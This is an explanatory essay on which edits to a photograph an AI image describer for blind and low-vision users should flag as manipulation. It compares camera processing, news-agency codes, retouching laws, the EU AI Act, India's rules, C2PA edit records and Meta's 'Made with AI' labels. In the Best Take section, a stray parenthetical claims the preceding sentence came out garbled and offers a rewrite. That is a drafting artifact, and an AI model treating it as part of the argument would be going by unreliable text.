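# Which image edits an AI image describer should flag as manipulation

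## Image describers and the range of edits they meet

An image describer is an AI system that puts an image into words. Its main users are blind and low-vision people (BLV users), who read their phones and computers through a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a screen or sends it to a braille display. Web authors can make a picture readable this way by attaching alt text, a written description, but Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024) note in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* that most online images have no good alt text. Image describers can supply the missing descriptions. Be My AI, a phone app feature, describes a photograph in a paragraph and then answers follow-up questions. Android's screen reader, TalkBack, does the same for pictures without alt text, according to Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*. Apple (2026)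 previewed a similar feature for its VoiceOver screen reader in May, with release due later in the year.

People and software have edited many of the pictures that these systems describe. Some edits change what a reasonable person would conclude from the picture, but many change nothing that matters, so designers have to decide which edits deserve a warning.

### What goes in and what comes out

An image describer takes in at least the image's pixels, the grid of colour values that makes it up. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel reported in 2024 that existing tools used only the pixels. They built a browser extension that also collects the page's title, address and text, along with any alt text. The extension scores each passage by how close it is to the image and how well it matches the image's content. The model then includes visible details from those passages in its description. For example, the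 model called a sofa "velvet-like" when it had only the pixels, but correctly called it chenille when it also had the shop's page.

Context of this kind can also introduce errors. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel note that a rental listing that falsely promises a basketball hoop could add a hoop to the image's description. A false caption is a worse case. It usually sits beside the picture and matches most of what is visible, so a system of this design would tend to score it highly. On 24 images from shops, news sites, social media and blogs, the extension's descriptions were about as accurate as descriptions from pixels alone. That result is reassuring for ordinary pages, but it is little evidence of how accurate the descriptions would be on deceptive ones.

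A describer could also read provenance metadata, which is attached to an image file and records how a camera or program made and edited the image. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain that Google's Pixel 10 phones attach this metadata to every JPEG from their camera app. Google Photos displays it in its "About" panel. Lynch and Hanna mention no screen reader or describer that uses the metadata.

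An image describer can respond to an edit in three ways: silence, a neutral mention or a flag. Suppose a friend posts a portrait with smoothed skin. If the describer outputs only "a woman smiling on a balcony", that is silence. A neutral mention states within the description, without a warning, that someone edited or generated the image, for example by adding that the skin looks retouched. A flag explicitly warns that the image may mislead about what it shows or where it comes from. Once users know that flags exist, they can also draw conclusions from silence. Lynch and Hanna cite research in which people wrongly assumed that unlabelled pictures involved no AI when only synthetic ones were labelled.

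### Why the user cannot check

BLV users have no independent way to confirm an image description, a problem that *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) traces through several earlier studies. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues had 20 BLV people use a describer for two weeks and collected 551 diary entries. The initial descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22.2% of the answers to users' requests were wrong. The mistakes, such as a wrong address or a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg, were hard to notice, and participants still rated the app 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. The app ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but their wrong answers would still sound just like right ones.

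Users can sometimes catch a describer's errors. For *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 users of Be My AI. One was told by the app about an object behind her. She searched, found nothing, and asked a sighted person, who saw nothing there either. Another knew her home well enough to dismiss objects that the app had wrongly reported beside her dogs. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) lists further tactics, such as retaking the photo from another angle or running it through several apps. These checks work much better for a user's own kitchen than for a news picture. The user can't touch or re-photograph a street in a distant city, and if two apps both describe "a flooded street", their agreement is evidence only of what the picture shows, not of whether the street flooded.

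### No photograph comes straight from the sensor

An image describer can't usefully flag every edited image, because it would flag every digital photograph. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024) describes the processing between the sensor and the finished picture. Each point on the sensor usually measures only one of red, green and blue, so software estimates the other two from neighbouring points (colour interpolation). About two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimates. Software also removes noise, the random flecks that are worst in low light, which sometimes loses fine detail. Lens correction brightens corners that the lens darkened and removes lens distortion. Further steps adjust the colours for daylight or lamplight, fit them to the range a screen can show (tone mapping) and sharpen the edges. Some pictures merge several exposures, such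 as a short one that keeps the bright sky and a long one that keeps the dark street, so they don't record a single instant.

These are routine edits, technical or cosmetic changes that don't alter what the image conveys. A material edit changes who, what, where or how things look in a way that could alter what a viewer concludes. A flag on an image that doesn't deserve one is a false alarm. Precision is the share of flagged images that deserved the flag. If the describer flags everything, its precision drops to the base rate, the share of misleading images among all those the user comes across, and the user learns nothing from hearing a flag.

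Routine camera processing can now change what a picture shows. In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026), from Samsung and the University of Toronto, explain that a model trained only to match the true pixels tends to give blurry results, while training for sharp, convincing pictures avoids the blur, often by inventing detail. Most of the invented detail is harmless texture. In their examples, though, AI zoom turned the letters R and M on a licence plate into A and N and altered the gaze and mouth of a face, and a night-time enhancement left a QR code unreadable. They propose storing 180 KB of extra data in the file, from which software could recover the picture without the invented detail. Google's Pixel 10 Pro zooms up to 100x with the help of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, according to Google's *10 things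 to know about the camera on Pixel 10*.

### The moon and the family photo

Two phone features show how hard it is to say where routine editing ends. MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) recounts how a Reddit user tried to prove in March 2023 that Samsung's zoomed photographs of the moon were fake. The user shrank a picture of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it, displayed it on a monitor and photographed the monitor from a distance. The phone's picture had considerably more detail than the one on the monitor.

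Samsung (2023) explained days later that its software detects the moon, merges more than ten frames, and then applies a deep-learning "detail enhancement engine", which owners can switch off. TechRadar's *Samsung denies that its S23 Ultra Space Zoom moon photos are fake* reported that the company denied overlaying another image on the photo. But merging can't explain the Reddit result, because no frame of a blurred picture contains the missing craters. The detail almost certainly came from what the model had learned from other pictures of the moon.

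Meding and Sorge are largely unconcerned about this because the moon's appearance does not change, the owner did photograph it, and the result is closer to what a person sees than the raw version would be. They make exceptions for frames with other objects, which may look falsely featureless beside the crisp moon, and for cases where the software mistakes something else for the moon, as it did with the monitor. Early evening is another exception, because Samsung says the software then darkens the sky around the moon. A description based on that picture could report dusk as night.

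Google's "Best Take" is the harder case. The owner takes several group shots within ten seconds, and the software picks faces smiling at the lens and blends them into one composite image. *How Best Take makes your group photos better* (Onyeukwu, 2024) quotes a Google product manager who says that the composite "feels true to their memory". A reviewer whose hands-on test is in the AI Incident Database wrote of "photographs of scenes that never actually happened". Both descriptions seem right, the first about memory and the second about fact.

 

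(That last sentence came out garbled. It should read: "The picture can match the family's memory and still show a moment that never occurred.")

Meding and Sorge point out that panoramas also join shots taken seconds apart, and few people object. Best Take differs because it singles out faces and changes their expressions. Within ten seconds, one person may stop smiling while the others laugh at a joke at that person's expense, and the software puts the smile back. Newer phones may do this automatically. Android Central's *How to use Best Take on a Google Pixel* describes a Pixel 10 version that analyses up to 150 photos and blends them in the background, although a reviewer at Android Authority could not get it to work properly.

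### Nine pictures in a feed

Imagine that a BLV user meets these nine pictures in one morning.

| Edit | Example | What changed in the pixels | What a viewer could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour grading | A friend's beach photo in amber tones | Every pixel shifts towards orange | The evening light was golden |
| Cropping | A rally, cut down to its packed front rows | The remaining pixels stay as they were; the rest are gone | The whole square was full |
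| Beauty filter | A selfie with smoothed skin and larger eyes | Parts of the face | The person looks like that |
| Body reshaping | A gym advert with a slimmed waist | The torso and the background beside it | The training produces that figure |
| Object removal | A house listing without its power lines | Thin strips, filled with invented sky | No power lines cross the plot |
| Composite | A politician pasted beside a convicted fraudster | One region comes from another photograph | The two met |
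| Satirical image or meme | A minister's head on a baby's body | One region, crudely replaced | Very little, unless someone takes a subtler joke literally |
| Synthetic image | A realistic airport explosion made from a text prompt | Software generated every pixel | An explosion took place |
| Miscaptioned photograph | An old flood photo posted as last night's | Nothing | The flood happened last night |

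A synthetic image is generated entirely by software, without using a photograph of the scene. A miscaptioned photograph is a genuine photograph presented with a false account of its time, place, people or event.

The amount of change in the pixels is a poor guide to the last column. Meding and Sorge show this with one picture altered twice. In one version they added a stylised pistol, and in the other they slightly changed the brightness around a hand. They then measured each version's root mean squared difference from the original. For a picture of *N* pixels, with original values *x* and altered values *y* in the three colour channels *c*, that is

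$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c}(x_{ic}-y_{ic})^2}$$

Both versions scored 1.83, though only one of them gives someone a weapon. Because the score is averaged over the whole picture, a small object adds little to it. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an object that covers a thousandth of the picture and differs from what was there by 60 steps scores about 1.9. An amber filter that moves every value by 20 steps scores 20, though on a beach photo it probably misleads nobody. The miscaptioned flood picture can mislead viewers completely, even though it scores zero.

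The same kind of edit can be harmless in one picture and misleading in another. Removing power lines from a holiday snap only tidies the picture, but removing them from a house listing hides something a buyer would want to know. The amber filter becomes a material edit when the picture shows a jumper for sale and the shopper is choosing by colour.

### Three questions inside "manipulated?"

Someone who asks whether a picture is manipulated may want to know whether a person or program edited it, whether AI did any of the work, or whether it misleads. The answers can easily differ for the same picture. Automatic removal of sensor dust is an edit that uses AI but misleads no one. Pasting in a pistol by hand is an edit without AI, but it misleads and could ruin someone's life. The old flood photograph misleads without any editing or AI.

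The three questions also call for different evidence. Provenance metadata can help with the first two, if the file still carries it. Lynch and Hanna write that Google has stopped sorting pictures into "AI" and "not AI" and now separates media with verifiable proof of how they were made from media without it. Such proof includes a trusted time-stamp, which might expose a false date, but it would not expose a caption that blames the wrong man for starting a fight. To catch that, a describer needs the caption and some knowledge of the event as well as the image. The European Union's AI Act combines the three questions in its definition of a deep fake, and Meding and Sorge find that even a Best Take family photo may fall under it.

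## Where newsroom codes, advertising laws and AI laws draw the line

News agencies, legislators and regulators have had to decide which edits matter, and several have published rules that list specific edits. News agencies forbid almost any change to what a photograph contains. Advertising laws in a few countries deal only with retouched bodies. The AI laws that took effect in 2026 in the European Union and India cover many more kinds of picture, but they exempt edits that don't change the meaning. Nobody wrote these rules for image describers, so designers should test each one before adopting it.

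### News photographs

*Telling the Story*, the standards of the American news agency Associated Press, allows its photographers to crop a picture, convert it to black and white, make normal colour adjustments, remove sensor dust, and dodge and burn (lighten or darken parts of the picture). They should make these edits only as far as clear and accurate reproduction requires. They may not blur a background or correct red-eye, the red pupils that a flash can cause. The agency's guidance on AI also bars staff from using generative tools to add or remove any element.

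Reuters has long allowed no additions, no deletions, and no changes of tone or colour that disguise part of a picture or alter its context. Anyone who materially alters a picture faces dismissal. The agency said, in an account carried by CBS News, that its staff use Photoshop's cloning tool, which copies one patch of an image over another, only to cover specks of dust.

The most detailed rules come from World Press Photo, a yearly photojournalism contest, and they would exclude many honest holiday photographs. Its *What counts as manipulation* bars entrants from removing a shadow, a spot of reflected light or a mark on someone's body, and from copying material along the border to make a neater crop possible. It allows AI noise reduction within limits, but AI enlargement disqualifies a picture because it introduces new information. According to Dewis's *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as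 a Photograph*, phone pictures qualify only if taken in standard mode, which rules out HDR (merged exposures), portrait and panorama modes.

An edit can break these codes without misleading anyone. The Toronto Star reported that in 2014 the Associated Press removed all of Narciso Contreras's pictures from its public archive after he admitted erasing a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture of a rebel fighter. Contreras had shared a Pulitzer Prize for coverage of the war in Syria. Some people thought the penalty too harsh because the picture's meaning was the same without the camera. EPUK, a British group of editorial photographers, recalls that World Press Photo disqualified Stepan Rudik in 2010 for removing a distracting detail. In Nieman Reports' *Detecting the Truth in Photos*, the Associated Press describes a funeral picture from Northern Ireland that it refused to distribute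 because someone had pixelated a man in the background at the request of the activists in charge.

A ban on edits, whether or not they change a picture's meaning, is practical because an editor doesn't have to argue about whether a missing camera matters. But the ban is much easier to enforce when the picture can be compared with the original. World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters* explains that since 2014, photographers whose entries reach the second-to-last round have had to submit their original camera files. An image describer normally gets only the finished picture, so it can't tell that a video camera once stood in the corner.

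### A darkened face and a misaligned sleeve

Even news organisations have to use judgement about colour changes. World Press Photo excludes a picture if the photographer added or removed an object, but it sends doubtful colour changes to its jury. Campbell (2014) recorded the standards of news organisations in *Integrity of the Image* and found that they relied on words such as "minor" and "excessive", which editors interpret case by case.

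The best-known case is *Time* magazine's June 1994 cover of O.J. Simpson. After police arrested Simpson, a former American football star, for murder, *Time* and *Newsweek* both put his police photograph on their covers. *Newsweek* left the tones largely unchanged, but *Time*'s artist darkened the picture, including Simpson's skin, and critics accused the magazine of making a Black defendant look more sinister. The artist hadn't added or removed any objects or people, so a rule against additions and deletions would have allowed the cover. The Associated Press's rules would have prohibited it, because they bar changes in density, contrast and colour that substantially alter the original scene.

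Kensington Palace released a family photograph of the Princess of Wales for Mother's Day in March 2024. The main picture agencies withdrew it within hours because part of Princess Charlotte's sleeve didn't line up. The Princess apologised the next day and said that she sometimes experimented with editing. The photograph was her first official portrait since her operation in January, and many people were looking to it for evidence that she was well. When people use a picture as evidence, one bad join gives them a reason to doubt the rest of it. A describer could reasonably treat the same small splice as trivial in a friend's album but mention it in a picture at the centre of a public dispute.

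News codes allow some composites and synthetic images. The Associated Press lets designers combine photographs if the result clearly looks like a graphic, not a photograph. Poynter (2023) reported that the agency will also publish an AI-generated picture if the picture itself is the news and the caption clearly labels it.

Newsroom codes cover captions as well as edits to the image. The Associated Press requires its journalists to label archive pictures as such and to avoid generic ones that readers could mistake for photographs of the story at hand. A news editor who runs an old flood photograph as last night's breaks this rule even if the image is unedited. Reuters' 2011 handbook put its advice on Photoshop and captions into a single guide.

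### Retouched bodies in advertising

Israel, France and Norway have passed laws that make advertisers label retouched bodies, but each law covers different retouching. Israel's, in effect since 2013, applies when editing makes a model look thinner. France's, passed in 2015, applies when editing makes a body look thinner or larger, while changes to hair colour, nose shape and skin need no label. The French label must read "retouched photography", Dazed reported, and a magazine that omits it risks a fine of €37,500, according to My Modern Met. Norway's law, in effect since July 2022, covers changes to a body's shape, size or skin, in influencers' paid posts as well as conventional adverts.

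An advert with smoothed skin therefore needs a label in Norway but not in France, while one with a slimmed waist needs a label in both countries. Smith reports in *Getty Images Now Requires Disclosure of Models Photoshopped To Look Thinner* that Getty applied the French test to contributors worldwide from October 2017.

These laws are narrow because legislators were concerned with the harm that impossible body shapes do to people's view of their own bodies. They don't cover a composite that puts a politician beside a fraudster, or a friend's retouched selfie, which isn't advertising. A describer could borrow their list of edits and their neutral wording, such as "Retouched photography," whether or not such labels help viewers.

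### Two duties and a four-part test in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, creates two duties that matter for pictures. Companies that provide AI image tools must put a machine-readable mark in the output and give people a way to detect it. Anyone who uses such a tool professionally must visibly label deep fakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain both duties with many examples. The guidelines are meant to guide the regulators who enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Breaching Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

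Companies can also sign a code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, as a recognised way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, companies that don't sign must show this in other ways, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's. If most large providers sign, developers of image describers will probably have fewer kinds of mark to support.

A picture that AI has generated or manipulated is a deep fake if it meets four conditions:

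1. It closely resembles its subject, though it need not be identical.
2. The subject exists, or plausibly could exist. Dragons and elephants driving cars are out.
3. The subject is a person, an object, a place, an event or an "entity", which here means an animal or other living thing.
4. The picture would falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful. "Authentic" concerns where the picture came from, and "truthful" concerns whether its content is correct.

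The fourth condition usually decides the case. An image can be a deep fake whatever its publisher intended. The European Commission also judges by the people likely to see the image, not by an average viewer. If they include children, elderly people or people who know little about AI, it may be enough that the image would fool them.

The same reasoning fits blind and low-vision users, although that passage doesn't mention them. A sighted viewer may notice a sixth finger or a smudged edge, but someone who hears only "a minister shakes hands with a convicted fraudster" gets neither clue. A fake that is obvious on screen can therefore become convincing when described.

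The examples use "deep fake" more broadly than people usually do. An AI-altered picture of two real footballers outside something like a stadium counts as one, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. A real car against a generated background is fine in an advert as long as the picture doesn't mislead people about the car. A generated product picture that makes the product look better than it is counts as a deep fake. By the same logic, a house listing photo would probably count too if an estate agent had used AI to remove the power lines from it.

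### Exempt edits

The duty to mark pictures exempts "standard editing", which the European Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. It also exempts changes that don't substantially alter the picture or its meaning. Examples of exempt edits include minor cropping, minor colour correction, sharpening, noise reduction, removing dust or red-eye, blurring faces, deleting backgrounds and colourising black-and-white pictures.

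Edits that require a mark include changes to a person's body shape or skin colour, face replacement and substantial facial modification. Extreme changes to colour, brightness or contrast require one if they change the picture's meaning. Adding or removing a person or object requires one if it changes the picture's meaning and substance, and a composite requires one if it changes how people or events appear.

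The EU exempts two edits that the Associated Press rejects, red-eye removal and the kind of pixelation that kept the Northern Irish funeral picture off the agency's wire. The EU and newsrooms agree more closely on the Simpson cover. If an artist made it today with an AI tool, the tool's provider would probably have to mark it, both because it darkens Simpson's skin and because it changes the picture's message.

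The duty to label deep fakes covers fewer images than the duty to add a hidden mark. The European Commission lists further changes that usually don't turn a picture into a deep fake, among them lighting adjustments, the removal of a passer-by and "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements". A selfie in which an AI beauty filter substantially reshapes the face could therefore carry a hidden mark but no visible label. Deep fakes for purely personal use don't need a label either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, released in May 2026, gave the example of family Christmas cards with deep fakes of the household. A resident who publicly posts a deep fake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy does need to label it.

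The list of edits is unsettled. In the same draft, from May, the European Commission required a mark on colourised black-and-white pictures, blurred faces and obscured backgrounds. By July it had moved all three to the exempt list, so accounts of the draft, including one by a law firm, are now out of date on colourising. The draft also required a mark on any composite or added object, but the final text requires one only if the edit affects what the picture conveys.

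Colourising shows why a describer can't simply copy the final list. The colours in a colourised picture are partly or wholly guesses. A describer that reports "a girl in a red coat" presents a guess as fact, and a BLV user can't see the slightly unnatural tint that might reveal it. A short, neutral mention of the colourising would help, even though EU law doesn't require a mark.

### Who was the passer-by?

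The hardest cases are edits that remove people or backgrounds. If a couple use AI to remove a stranger who wandered into their wedding photograph, that is probably a minor change under the European Commission's approach. But if a minister denies having attended a contract signing and his office uses the same tool to remove him from a photograph of it, the edit destroys evidence, even though it may alter the same number of pixels.

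Background edits are just as hard to classify. The European Commission lists deleting a background as an exempt edit in its guidelines, which makes sense for a portrait on a staff page. It makes much less sense for a photo of a mayor in front of a riot, if the mayor claims that the evening was calm. The Commission also warns that substantial AI editing of backgrounds in journalistic pictures may affect their truthfulness, so whether an edit is exempt depends on the type of picture and how people will use it.

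Whether an edit changes an image's meaning is a sensible test for someone who has both the original and the edited version. The provider of an editing tool has both, at least briefly, although its software would rarely know who the minister was. A describer usually has only the edited version. It may detect something odd about a patch of wall, but it can't judge the importance of a person who has left no trace in the picture. If a record of edits survived, it could show that someone used a removal tool, but not necessarily who was removed.

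### Evident satire

The maker of a deep fake for satire, art or fiction must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. To qualify as satire, a picture has to be evidently satirical to the people who see it. The European Commission names three kinds of evidence: a recognisable style, such as irony or exaggeration; a setting that people associate with satire; and what the audience expects. The ordinary label applies if the audience could be unsure, or if the picture mixes creative and informative purposes.

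An altered scene that clearly mocks a politician's decisions would qualify, but a generated picture of celebrities doing things they never did would not if it had no satirical or similar purpose. The labelling duty may not apply at all to the picture of the minister's head on a baby's body, because nobody would take it for real and it therefore fails the second condition of the deep-fake test.

A describer can meet the lighter duty fairly well with a neutral mention. "An altered image shows the minister as a crying baby" discloses the edit and leaves the joke intact. But much of the evidence for satire lies outside the picture. A joke from a satirical website can turn up an hour later in someone's feed without the website's name. The European Commission doesn't expect makers to foresee every later share, which is fair to them but doesn't help the person who sees the picture in that feed.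 A describer would have to judge from the page its user is reading, and a flag may be right there even though the original post needed only a light disclosure.

### How far the guidelines answer Meding and Sorge

Meding and Sorge complained in 2024 that the AI Act exempted "standard editing" without defining it. They also found the Act unclear on what made an alteration substantial, whether a person had to be able to perceive it, and how the Act applied to Google's Best Take.

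The European Commission has now published a definition and dozens of examples, which should settle most everyday cases. Its factors for deciding whether an alteration is substantial include the format, type of media and style, but the effect on meaning is central, and there is no minimum number of changed pixels. In Meding and Sorge's pair of altered pictures, the pasted-in pistol would need a mark if AI had added it, but the change in brightness would not. Best Take isn't named in the examples, but they include face replacement and composites that change how people appear.

 

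Google would therefore probably have to mark a Best Take picture, while the family that shares it would owe nobody a label.

The definition works less well for borderline edits. Standard editing is supposed to generate nothing new, yet the exempt examples include filling in missing pixels, completing the edges of a picture and colourising it. All three generate new content, though they may fit the separate exemption for insubstantial changes. The European Commission also relies heavily on the word "minor" without saying how to measure it.

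Cameras can also change a picture's meaning by accident. Sharpening for clarity is exempt, but an AI zoom that gets a licence plate wrong, as in the example from Masud and colleagues, changes what the picture conveys. A phone maker can't inspect every photograph for such errors. Meding and Sorge's objection still applies here, because a company may be unable to tell in advance whether a feature is exempt.

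### India's good-faith exclusion

India amended its information-technology rules in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information". The term means audio or visual material that someone has created or altered with a computer so that it appears real, and that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for the real thing. The definition doesn't require AI, so an image made by pasting a politician beside a fraudster by hand in Photoshop can fall within it. The EU's AI Act would not apply to that image.

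The Indian rules exclude routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it doesn't materially alter the substance, context or meaning. They also exclude the use of computers solely to improve accessibility or description, so most image describers should fall outside the definition.

The "good faith" part of the Indian test depends on the editor's intentions, which the EU disregards in defining a deep fake. Intentions are relevant when a regulator is choosing whom to punish, but they matter much less to someone listening to a description, because an honest mistake can mislead that person as badly as a lie. A describer also has little evidence of what an editor intended, so it can use only the part of the test about meaning.

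### The edits side by side

The EU column below is for edits made by AI. "Mark" means a machine-readable mark, and "label" means a notice that people can perceive. Some entries for India are interpretations of the general definition in its rules, because the rules name only a few edits.

| Edit | News-photo codes | Body-retouching laws | EU AI Act | India's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction, dust removal | Allowed, within limits | Not covered | Exempt | Excluded |
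| Ordinary colour correction | Allowed | Not covered | Exempt if minor | Excluded if the meaning survives |
| Extreme darkening or colour change | Forbidden if it substantially alters the scene | Norway covers altered skin | Mark if the meaning changes | Covered if realistic and material |
| Cropping | Allowed | Not covered | Exempt if minor | Probably excluded if in good faith |
| Blurring a face | Refused in the funeral case | Not covered | Exempt | Probably excluded if in good faith |
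| Colourising a black-and-white picture | Not among the permitted edits | Not covered | Exempt (the draft required a mark) | Unclear |
| Smoothing skin | Removing marks on the body is forbidden | Label in Norway, none in France | Mark if the change to the face is substantial | Depends on the effect |
| Slimming a body | Forbidden | Label in Norway, France and Israel | Mark | Covered if realistic and material |
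| Removing a person or object | Forbidden | Not covered | Mark if the meaning changes | Covered if realistic and material |
| Composite | Forbidden if it looks like a photograph | Not covered | Mark if it changes how people or events appear | Covered if it appears real |
| Evident satire | Must clearly be a graphic | Not covered | Light disclosure if it is a deep fake | Outside if nobody would take it for real |
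| Synthetic image | Forbidden, except with a label when it is the story | Not covered | Mark, and label if it is a deep fake | Covered if it shows a realistic person or event |
| Genuine photograph, false caption | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### What an image describer can borrow

Article 50 doesn't require a describer to warn anyone about the pictures it describes. Its duties concern AI output, and the European Commission says that even AI-written alt text and image captions don't need to be marked. The AI Act also doesn't require a platform to label pictures it only passes on for other people, although the Commission encourages platforms to preserve existing marks. The EU's Digital Services Act, however, lists prominent markings on convincing fakes among the measures the largest platforms may use to reduce risks to society. These markings can cover fakes made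 with any tool.

Developers of describers can still use the marks. The European Commission expects providers to offer detection with results people can read, and it wants standard detectors that any third party can build into its own software, ideally to run on the user's device. A describer could run such a detector and state the result in a sentence. But a missing mark would prove very little, because pictures made before 2 August 2026 don't need one, tools already on the market by then have until 2 December to comply, and edits made by hand without AI never need one.

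Visible labels should also reach blind and low-vision users. The European Commission writes that a label must be accessible to people with disabilities, but that Article 50 creates no accessibility requirements beyond those in existing law. A screen reader can't detect a small "AI" badge printed into the corner of a picture, but an AI image describer can at least read it aloud.

Two pictures from the morning feed break almost none of these rules. One is the rally photo cropped to show only the packed front rows. News codes allow cropping, the EU exempts it when it is minor, and cropping by hand involves no AI. The crop would conflict with the Associated Press's general requirement that pictures be accurate, but not with any rule about a specific edit.

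The other case is the old flood photograph with last night's date. The AI Act, the platform measure in the Digital Services Act and India's definition all concern pictures that someone has generated or altered, so none of them covers it. The news codes do cover it, and they work because an editor can find out when and where the photographer took the picture.

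## What edit records and platform labels have done in practice

Unlike a news editor, an image describer can't ask the photographer what was done to a picture, so it depends on the edit record attached to the file and any label a platform adds to the post. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began labelling pictures that had any recorded trace of generative AI. The results are the best evidence so far of what happens when the threshold for a label is very low.

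### One photograph, four entries

The main standard for edit records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe co-founded. Its records, called Content Credentials, list the actions that people or programs have taken on a picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* explains that each record also contains cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the file that tie the record to the picture. According to C2PA (2025), software can check whether anyone has tampered with the record, whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and whether the record belongs to the picture. C2PA presents this as a complement to fact-checking, not a replacement.

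Some of the records' vocabulary comes from IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* lists terms for where a picture came from. A C2PA record must take its source type from that list or from C2PA's own additions, according to *c2pa 0.79.5*, a code library's documentation on Docs.rs.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a street market, crops it and warms the colours. She then removes a lamp post with generative fill, a Photoshop tool that replaces a selected area with generated pixels. The action names below come from Docs.rs' *s2pa 0.1.0*, a code package for the standard.

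| Step | Action | IPTC source type | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the picture | c2pa.created | Digital capture sampled from real life | Whether the caption is true |
| Crop | c2pa.cropped | Human-edited media, if the program adds a type | What lay outside the new edges |
| Warmer colours | c2pa.color_adjustments | Human-edited media, if the program adds a type | Whether the change matters |
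| Generative fill | Probably c2pa.edited | Edited using Generative AI | What stood there before |

C2PA's guidance uses a similar example, in which a newspaper's media desk opens a photojournalist's picture, crops it and darkens its corners. The standard is still changing. C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 in January, and Google's code already refers to version 2.4.

The source types distinguish some edits that matter from some that don't. A phone picture merged from several exposures has its own term, so a describer could tell it from a composite of different scenes. "Algorithmically-altered media" covers changes such as sharpening and noise reduction that leave the main content alone, which is close to the definition of a routine edit. But the program that writes the record sets the term, so a phone maker that regarded its AI zoom as sharpening could use this term even if the zoom had altered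 a licence plate.

IPTC defines "Edited using Generative AI" as any augmentation, correction or enhancement with a generative model, so the term covers both removing a dust speck and inserting a pistol. In September 2024, IPTC retired its term for "minor human edits" in favour of "human-edited media", which covers edits of any size made with non-generative tools.

Some C2PA records may contain thumbnails and list earlier files as "ingredients" of the finished one. If a thumbnail of the market before the fill survived, a describer could compare it with the final picture and report that a lamp post was missing. The code library can also mark a region of interest, which might show the describer where to look. These extras would partly solve the problem of judging an edit without the original, but only if the software saved them and nobody removed them.

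### What a screenshot removes

A record of this kind is easy to lose. In June 2024 the photography site PetaPixel uploaded a picture from Meta's own image generator to Instagram, which labelled it as AI. PetaPixel then uploaded a screenshot of the same picture, and Instagram added no label, even though Meta's watermark was still visible. Instagram also added no label when an edited photograph was pasted into a new Photoshop document and saved again before uploading.

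If someone takes a screenshot of the market picture, the screenshot has none of the four entries. The describer loses the evidence of the generative fill and the evidence that a camera took the picture. IPTC has a term for screen captures, but using it wouldn't restore the history. Without a record, a describer can't distinguish a picture whose history someone deliberately removed from one taken before these records existed.

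Someone who wants to pass off a fake can also remove the metadata by taking a screenshot, while a photographer who preserves it exposes every small correction to whatever rule a platform applies.

### "Made with AI"

Meta's labels grew out of a case about a video of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* recounts that in May 2023 a Facebook user posted a version edited to loop one moment and suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule because nobody had used AI to alter it. The board recommended that Meta label AI-altered media that could mislead, instead of removing it.

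Meta began putting "Made with AI" labels on pictures in May 2024. It relied on the signals that AI tools leave in a file, a much simpler test than whether a picture could mislead, which is hard to automate. According to Instagram's help page in June 2024, the label applied to content created or edited with third-party AI tools. The looped Biden clip would not have received a label based on those signals.

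Photographers soon complained about the labels. Peter Yan asked the head of Instagram why his photograph of Mount Fuji had one, and said he had only cleaned up some spots. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) reported that he had removed a rubbish bin with a generative tool. According to Futurism's *Facebook Is Already Mistakenly Tagging Real Photos as "Made With AI"*, Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, said Instagram had forced the label on his post even though he had unchecked it. A film photographer said he had used no generative fill.

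Complaints like these can't show how often the label was wrong, because people whose labels were right had little reason to post about them. PetaPixel's tests are more useful because they isolate the cause. Its staff used generative fill to remove a tiny speck from a photograph of Istanbul's Galata Tower, and Instagram labelled the photograph. When they removed the same speck with the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill or the Clone Stamp, the result looked the same but got no label. A writer at Fstoppers had a similar experience after asking the AI tool to remove one highlight at the edge of a frame.

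### The speck, the kitten and the sky

PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) extended the test to other tools a month later. The table combines results from both rounds.

| What changed | Tool | "Made with AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| A speck of dust disappeared | Generative Fill | Yes |
| The same kind of speck disappeared | Clone Stamp and two other older tools | No |
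| A kitten replaced a dog | Generative Fill | Yes |
| New surroundings appeared beyond the frame | Generative Expand | Yes |
| A lamp post disappeared | Lightroom's Generative Remove | No |
| A different sky appeared | Sky Replacement | No |
| Software generated the whole picture | DALL-E or Adobe Firefly | Yes |
| Software generated the whole picture | Stable Diffusion's online version | No |

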